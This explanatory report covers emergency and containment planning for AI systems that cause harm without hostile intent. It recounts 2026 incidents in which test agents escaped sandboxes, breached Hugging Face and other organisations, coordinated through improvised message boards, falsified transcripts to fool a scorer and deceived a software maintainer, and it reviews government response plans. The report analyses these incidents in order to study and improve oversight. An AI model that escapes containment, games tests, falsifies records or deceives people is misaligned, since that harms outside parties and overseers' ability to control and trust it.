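# Emergency and containment protocols for highly capable AI systems without hostile intent

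## What an AI emergency without hostile intent is

An AI emergency without hostile intent is an incident in which a capable AI system exceeds the authority people gave it and causes or risks causing serious harm, without aiming to harm or defeat anyone. Emergency and containment protocols are the plans that developers, governments and armed forces make for such incidents. They set out who decides what has gone wrong, who may order the system stopped, how to keep the damage from spreading, and when the system may run again. Much of the practice behind these plans comes from cybersecurity, where attackers usually cause the incidents.

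A 2026 case shows the main features of such an emergency on a small scale. Anthropic was testing the hacking skill of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. As Tarre reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulated environment without internet access. But a configuration fault in an outside supplier's test environment left the internet within reach. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, was working as an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools. It entered a real organisation's systems, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, it continued even after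 recognising that the system was real. Nobody had asked it to attack an outsider, and it was carrying out its exercise on the wrong target.

### What counts as loss of control

Whether Anthropic lost control of its model depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by a large international group of experts, reserves "loss of control" for severe cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Claude incident does not meet the second condition, because Anthropic could end the runs and suspend its cybersecurity evaluations.

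*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a broader definition. It defines loss of control as any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition does not depend on the cost of recovery. Suppose an agent with access to a power company's controls begins to switch equipment off but stops at the operator's first command. RAND's definition includes this incident because oversight failed and a catastrophe was possible, while the narrower definition excludes it because the operator regained control at once. The Claude incident is less clear under RAND's definition, since oversight failed but a few hundred database rows may not amount to a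 potential catastrophe.

Some official definitions cover even less serious incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares these definitions and gives the example of a coding system that deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The deletion counts as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks whether humans can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that cheats on an exam arguably counts too. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 lists operation beyond the intended scope among its criteria, so it would fairly clearly cover the Claude incident.

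The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this wording left it open whether a situation would qualify if recovery were possible but very costly. The 2026 wording includes such situations. This is useful for emergency planning because a response plan may decide the outcome when people can still regain control, whereas only precautions taken beforehand help when nobody can. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its framework on this distinction.

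The narrow definition seems better. Stix and colleagues worry that using "loss of control" loosely will lead to false alarms and then to general disbelief, so they propose three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment, though they acknowledge that none of their boundaries is exact. On this scale the Claude incident is a deviation. Still, a plan that starts only when control has become extremely hard to regain starts too late, so emergency plans have to cover many incidents that fall short of loss of control.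 In February 2026, before the incidents of that spring and summer, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control.

### Four sources of an emergency

These definitions classify incidents mainly by severity and difficulty of recovery. They don't specify the cause, though the response depends a good deal on it.

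People can misuse AI systems. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware. In such cases, the hostile intent is entirely human. The AI system does what its user wants, and police and security teams already know this kind of opponent.

A system can also work against human control. So far the clearest examples come from laboratories. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when the experimenters confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. If a far more capable system did this outside the laboratory, and people could not readily regain control, the result would be adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works to undermine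 human control. The goal in the experiment came from the experimenters, however, so a system may act against the people who supervise it without aiming to defeat them.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is an example of overreach, which means pursuing an assigned task through actions outside the authorised scope. Opus 4.7 crossed a boundary to reach its target, whereas the laboratory models disabled the means people would have used to notice and correct their behaviour. An overreaching agent could do both within the same hour, so a responder who has classed an incident as overreach should be ready to revise that classification.

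The remaining source is a fault, or a cascade among several systems, in which no single system need be pursuing anything improper. In a hypothetical example from Gruetzemacher, many AI agents compete automatically for resources and exhaust a power supply or a financial market's liquidity before any human can intervene. When such a failure leaves humans unable to control the systems, it is accidental loss of control. Control can also be lost more slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively cede control, and Gruetzemacher counts as accidental the long dependence on AI systems that leaves society unable to decide to switch them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such over-reliance separately, as "passive" loss of control.

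Real incidents do not always fit under one heading. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. Each agent was overreaching, but a swarm is also an interaction among systems, so correcting one agent would not necessarily have stopped it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an automatically generated label that attributes the Claude incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The label is accurate, but the incidents were also overreach, and a team that works only from the word "malfunction" will repair the network settings and may never ask why one of the models carried on.

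### What "intent" can mean for an AI system

Talk of intent in these incidents often concerns people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, its chief executive Clement Delangue wrote that there was "no malicious intent on their part", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He meant OpenAI. His remark leaves open what the agents were pursuing. (Military rules use "hostile intent" in yet another sense, for the threat of imminent force.)

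"Hostile intent" is hard to apply to an AI system itself because nobody can observe the system's motives directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore defines even deception by outputs and effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming consciousness or experience. The system's own account of its reasons is also weak evidence. In tests, models have made false statements about their actions, and training that penalises such behaviour can teach a model to produce outputs that the monitor doesn't detect.

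The remaining difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit several objectives. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Until then, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had predicted the same behaviour, so watching the agent succeed could not have shown which objective it had learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. A related failure, goal misspecification, occurs when the goal people set is a poor stand-in for what they want. The resulting objective need not be hostile in either case.

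It helps to replace the question "was it hostile?" with three narrower ones.

- What did the system do?
- What objective best explains it?
- Does it adapt when something obstructs it?

Records of commands, connections and files can answer the question of conduct without any theory of motive. They can also bring out differences that a common label hides. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while an internal Anthropic research model, in a separate incident, stopped once it had concluded the same thing, as IntelliNews reported. ("Recognising" is already a small step of interpretation, from what a model does or writes to what it has registered.)

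An AI system's objective has to be inferred, and often the evidence will not be enough to determine it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes OpenAI's finding that its agents hacked parts of the company's internal systems to cheat on tests or to gain greater freedom of movement. Cancelling the test would remove the reason to continue for an agent seeking only a test score, but not for one seeking freedom of movement. The two explanations can also be the same, since an agent may seek freedom of movement in order to cheat. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) makes the more general point that very capable systems could pursue self-preservation and resources as means to almost any final goal, including a benign one.

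For containment, the most important question is whether the system adapts to the response. Responders can partly test this by blocking a route and watching what happens next. According to Gruetzemacher, an adversarial system adapts and works against the response, while accidental dynamics stop when people break the connections that sustain them. This is plausible for a cascade but fits overreach badly, and Gruetzemacher allows that some cases overlap. Agents are useful because they can reach a goal despite obstacles, so an agent with an ordinary task may treat a blocked connection as another obstacle. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list circumventing shutdown mechanisms to continue a task among the documented behaviours of AI systems. To responders, this may look much like resistance by an enemy, even when the system is only pursuing its task. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite the computer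 scientist Stuart Russell, who sees the danger in a system's competence rather than in malevolence.

A system without hostile intent can still be hard to stop and can still cause harm. Stix and colleagues divide an incident's persistence into two parts: how hard it is to prevent further unintended actions by the system, and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded it in the hour it was available. Ending the model's run prevents further actions by the model but does not remove the package from those systems.

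### The ordinary incident-response cycle

Computer-security teams have a procedure they can follow without first knowing the motive behind an incident. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described it as a cycle of four phases in the 2012 revision of its guide SP 800-61.

1. Preparation, in which an organisation assigns roles and authority, including the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment.
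2. Detection and analysis, in which staff establish that an incident is under way and what it affects.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery. Containment stops the incident from spreading or doing more harm, eradication removes its cause, and recovery restores normal service.
4. Post-incident review, whose lessons feed back into preparation.

With an AI agent, containment might mean cutting its network access, eradication might mean revoking the credentials it took and removing the files it left behind, and recovery might mean rebuilding a damaged database. Containment begins before anyone has removed the cause, and perhaps before anyone knows what it is. Gruetzemacher calls removing the cause "threat neutralization" and insists that it come before people relax the containment, since otherwise the original problem would return.

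In April 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2012 revision. The new version, Revision 3, organises the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect correspond to the old preparation phase, Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, and improvement continues throughout all six. The model changed because incidents used to be rare, narrow in scope and over within a day or two, but are now frequent and often take weeks or months to recover from. Organisations may use whichever model suits them, and Gruetzemacher still uses the four phases, with a separate step for verifying that the incident is what it seems.

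Revision 3 advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they identify them, often before recovery is complete, a change of emphasis that matters particularly for AI developers. Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated back to April.

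Revision 3's definition of an incident suits non-hostile systems fairly well because it doesn't require intent. An occurrence qualifies if it endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or if it violates law or security policy, so Opus 4.7's intrusion would count. Yet all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give describe things an attacker does, and they remark that organisations have no direct control over their adversaries' tactics. A team trained on such examples will know what to do about stolen credentials but will have had less practice with an intruder whose developer may be able to read its records, change its instructions and switch it off.

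## Incidents of 2026 and how they were noticed, stopped and reported

OpenAI was able to switch off the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it did not start doing so until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out on its own. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents misbehave in similar ways, and had mostly treated it as a security vulnerability to fix. Three other incidents that year, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), at Anthropic and on Australia's Medicare portal, help show which of these problems were specific to OpenAI.

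### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a flag, as in Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the full ability of a research model that it did not plan to release. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computer environments closed off from other systems, and gave them no direct access to the internet. Many of the tasks probably had no solution by the permitted route, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests.

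Agents had found ways round such limits well before July. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in an internal service that supplies software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the service became a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

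On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. Responders found that agents had obtained administrator rights over it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the weakness. The people leading the incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built another message board and reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

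METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

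On 10 July one agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users exposed online and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents got into the production systems that serve the company's customers. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrative access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after the first command on a single worker. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

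Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it had to piece together more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

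Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys for security tools, and took control of an underlying machine. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, so the two companies were evidently investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, their link to the Hugging Face intrusion might have taken much longer to emerge, although Hugging Face's records did contain the name of an OpenAI server.

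The attack reached a turning point around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, apparently without anyone planning it, when a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had gone. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but does not know which. The remaining agents still copied private source code on 13 July, until Hugging Face cut them off. OpenAI needed ten days after its alert to finish shutting the models down. It blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

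### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

AISI, a British government body that tests advanced models, responded faster. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven different models attempted a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Agents built on Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of their 43 runs, and those built on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of their 35 runs. These rates are less informative than they seem, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left for them.

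In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who approve changes to the project, and used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Other actions included sending harmful files to real people and planting hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

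The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, before publishing its account, and together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. AISI made the incident public on 4 August, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reported. AISI found no real-world harm. A maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

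AISI's staff had an easier decision than OpenAI's staff had on 27 June. AISI's staff saw a malicious proposal on a stranger's project and had 122 runs to stop. OpenAI's alert concerned activity inside its own research network, where a test of hacking skill routinely produces suspicious traffic. But AISI's warning came from general network monitoring three days after the behaviour began, and AISI was not monitoring the runs themselves as they happened.

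### Anthropic's three organisations and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had strayed from capture-the-flag exercises into the systems of three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The harm included the exposure of live data and the spread of a malicious package to outside systems. The earliest intrusion had gone unnoticed since April, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. That review took nine days at most, and the evidence had presumably been in Anthropic's records all along.

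The fourth case concerns the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent went outside its scope there on 18 June, and the Australian government was notified 84 days later, on 10 September. By contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after its own alert. The 84 days could reflect slow detection or slow reporting, depending on when OpenAI learned of the activity. The effect on the people who run the portal is much the same in either case, because they cannot look for damage until they know about the intrusion.

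### How long each step took

The table counts every delay from the first known activity against an outsider. A dash marks a missing date.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 11 July | 25 July | April | 18 June |
| Developer or tester noticed | 19 July (8 days) | 28 July (3 days) | 21 to 30 July (82 to 120 days) | — |
| Affected party heard from developer or tester | 20 July (9 days) | GitHub, by 4 August (10 days at most) | — | 10 September (84 days) |
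| Developer or tester told the public | 21 July (10 days) | 4 August (10 days) | 30 July (91 to 120 days) | — |

For Hugging Face, the delays are counted from the entry into its production systems. Dubach, a blogger who has summarised Hugging Face's own timeline, dates the first recovered action of the campaign to 9 July, and counting from then would add two days to each delay in that column. The column also makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because it leaves out the earlier warnings. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and 22 days before responders began to stop the runs on 19 July. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but a better monitor would not by itself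 have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff received an alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

OpenAI has since changed both the monitor and the rule for responding to alerts. It now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article also suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking. METR's findings a month later support Carreira's view fairly well but contradict that suggestion. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

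According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine their records and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. They went into Hugging Face largely for clues about how this check worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

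METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol classed 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These numbers are weak evidence. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR also had no time to check the results closely. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove unpublished information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed apart from the cuts it marks.

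The order of events is better evidence. Agents that could already calculate the flag, many of which had concluded that their task was impossible, had little reason to steal solutions. They still needed a way to make the flag look honestly obtained. METR's reading is therefore more likely than OpenAI's, although the two overlap, since another agent's records could help with either purpose.

Investigators can rely on a system's records to establish what it did only if the system cannot alter them, and here it sometimes could. Agents falsified the recorded results of commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. METR found only small tests of falsification, but it could not rule out more sophisticated ones. In the cases it examined, agents that wrote about altering transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they very rarely wrote about evading humans. However, agents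 did disguise some of the malicious material they sent to Hugging Face with innocuous descriptions. METR also searched for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

AISI similarly concluded that its agent acted as it did to complete its challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and behaved the same way, so an impossible task cannot be the whole explanation. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real and, according to its technical paper as quoted by Willison (2026), how far it recognised that it was acting against real people.

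### How well "non-hostile" fits

On the available evidence, the Hugging Face agents were not hostile, in the sense that they did not aim to harm or defeat anyone. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited. But such restraint was rare. Over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began soon joined in.

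"Overreach" describes these agents less well, because it means pursuing an assigned task. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents were trying to get a passing mark rather than to pass the test, and they tried to defeat a check that they believed people had set up to catch cheating. Some gave up their own chance of a passing mark to run experiments that might help the others, though nobody had given them that aim, so a responder who expected each agent to pursue only its own task would have misjudged them.

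AISI's case is harder to call "non-hostile" because the agent tried to deceive a particular person into accepting harmful code. If AISI is right about its goal, the deception was a means of completing the challenge, and the agent still fits the definition. But a swindler who lies for prize money has no wish to hurt his victim either, and the victim would hardly call him non-hostile. Opus 4.7 also fits the definition, since it was trying to get the flag in its exercise. So does the Anthropic research model that stopped where Opus 4.7 went on, so the label could not have been used to predict which of them would need stopping. Whether the Medicare agent fits remains open, because the dates of the activity and the notice are not evidence of motive.

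The severity of the incident is a good argument against calling the agents "non-hostile" at all. Hugging Face lost private code and had to replace credentials whatever the agents wanted, and their persistence toward a test score kept the intrusion going for days. A member of the investigating team, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A response team that relaxes when it hears "non-hostile" will repeat the decision of 27 June. The label is more useful for working out what might end the behaviour than for judging severity. The rebuild of 6 July closed one route but did not change the agents' reasons for looking for another. If METR is right about the scorer, telling the agents that nobody would check their records might have removed much of their reason to continue, though it would have made no difference to a thief.

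The test conditions limit how far these cases apply elsewhere. At OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, people had told the agents to hack something. OpenAI and AISI had switched safeguards off, AISI had left the internet open on purpose, and OpenAI had let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, which made them more likely to join the message board. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its commercial products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold cut in July would have left about seven attackers out of 700, and so few might never have found one another. But a single agent both found the credentials that opened the way into Hugging Face and made the first breach of its production systems.

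AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It still concludes that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models. Developers run their newest models in internal research, often with the fewest safeguards.

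## Government emergency plans and what they leave out

The companies and the testing institute behind the incidents of 2026 stopped the agents themselves. If similar agents got into a power company's control systems and their developer took eight days to notice, as OpenAI did in July, officials would need to know which plan applied, who could declare an emergency, who was in charge and what they could make the developer tell them. They would also need to know whether the plan covered an AI system that nobody had told to attack.

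The general emergency laws of the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China mostly cover the damage an AI system might do, whatever caused it. But none of the four has an agreed point at which an AI incident becomes an emergency, although China has come closest. The American and British governments also depend largely on developers choosing to tell them what is happening.

### United States: plans for cyberattacks

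An AI agent that broke into a power company would look like a hacker at first, so American officials would probably start from the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. CISA's *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025), a proposed revision from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, divides the response into four parts. Asset response helps the victim protect and restore its systems, threat response pursues whoever is responsible, intelligence support supplies information about the threat, and affected entity response is the victim's own effort. A 2016 presidential directive assigned asset response to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, threat response to the FBI, and intelligence support to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The draft offers a flexible structure rather than step-by-step instructions.

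Asset response would work much the same regardless of the agent's goal. Threat response fits less well, because the FBI would be pursuing a company whose engineers would probably be best able to stop the agent.

The federal plan for AI itself is less detailed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine. The relevant passage, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), covers planning for cases where "systems fail", which need not involve an attacker. It assigns the work to NIST, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in partnership with the AI and cybersecurity industries. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the Action Plan a "high-level blueprint" that left questions of authority open.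 It recommended making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and preparing contingency plans for particular scenarios. In May 2026, ten months after the Action Plan came out, Raunak and Cihon, who work at NIST, were still "sketching the problem space".

CISA also has a playbook for AI security incidents, which mainly tells organisations how to report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI products. It grew out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. The first brought more than 50 experts from governments and companies to Microsoft's offices in Virginia for four hours in June 2024, Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The second tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber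 Tabletop Exercise*.

The first exercise used a definition that fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. SecurityWeek quoted it as covering incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information stored on them. Hugging Face's production systems were not part of OpenAI's agents, nor had the agents enabled or created them, so the definition did not cover them. Hugging Face could still have reported an ordinary cyber incident, but a team working from this definition would be looking for damage to an AI system rather than damage caused by one.

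In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases where one or more agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, and so compromise the limits on their task or the measures that ensure human oversight. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use in place of AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

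This definition doesn't depend on intent. It treats the AI system as the source of the incident rather than its target, and it includes actions outside computing, such as moving machinery or making payments without authority. The Hugging Face agents and Opus 4.7 fit it easily. It is much broader than loss of control, since it doesn't matter how hard it is to regain control. But it may leave out one kind of accident. If many trading agents each stay within their instructions but together drain a market of liquidity, nobody is in control, yet this may not count as a control incident because no agent has compromised any limit.

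The practices are also voluntary advice to developers and evaluators, not a plan for government. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should make any reports the law requires and can then choose to share further information about control incidents with NIST and the National Security Agency. Each developer should set its own severity criteria. The agencies list a common severity score as an area for future work.

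The government also has not settled who would lead its response. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As announced, its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and write recommendations, not to run the response to an incident. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and system failures and recommend ways to improve the response, including under powers the government already has. It has 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the office that manages the federal workforce, and none comes from CISA.

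Officials have begun to give developers instructions. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said that the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and patch their systems. A company that wants good relations with the government will probably comply. The task force is considering mandatory reporting, which would help with a company that doesn't comply or hasn't yet noticed its agents' behaviour.

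The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as protection against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An AI agent that nobody misused is not the task force's main concern, although prosecutors could still ask whether its developer had broken the law.

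Some states are acting separately. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked two state agencies, including his Office of Emergency Services, to recommend by 16 November how the state could require a "kill switch" and extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom uses "loss of control" more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, since he includes the summer's hackings. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists among its reasons cases of AI agents working, alone and together, to defeat their developers' security protocols.

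### United Kingdom: AI as a chronic risk

Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, provided the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. For these kinds of damage, the cause does not matter, so a long blackout could qualify whether a storm or an AI agent caused it. The Act also covers damage to national security, but only from war or terrorism, so an AI system without hostile intent would not normally qualify on that ground.

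*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that the department that deals with a subject in normal times also plans for its emergencies and leads the response to them. The COBR Directorate, a crisis and resilience unit formed in 2025, helps ministers reach decisions across government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would presumably lead the response to an AI emergency, though the department responsible for energy would have a strong claim if the emergency caused power cuts.

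It is harder to tell how far these departments have prepared for loss of control. The government publishes two national risk assessments. The National Risk Register covers emergencies that could happen within the next few years, and gives each a reasonable worst-case scenario and a responsible department. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers slower changes that wear down the economy and security, such as climate change and the effects of AI. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He did not commit to including them, but replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the existing register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control.

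The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Defence Online (2026) reported that the register added seven risks. The additions that the Cabinet Office names include a failure of digital resilience, national disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but not loss of control over AI.

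This classification matters because the government tests its readiness against worst-case scenarios, so planners have nothing specific to test if a risk has no scenario. One reasonable defence of leaving out loss of control is that hospitals need the same generators whatever causes a blackout, but a blackout plan doesn't tell anyone how to stop an agent that keeps switching the power off. The Cabinet Office describes a similar problem with pandemics. Before Covid-19 it based its worst case on influenza, and it has since widened its planning to all five routes by which a disease can spread. Planners could prepare for AI in the same way, by focusing on the routes through which a system can do harm rather than on a single imagined culprit.

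A second parliamentary question concerned the mechanisms for coordinating preparation for loss of control across government. Narayan (2026), answering for the science department on 5 March in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to AISI's research and to a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Such research may help prevent an emergency, but it doesn't settle who would contact whom during one.

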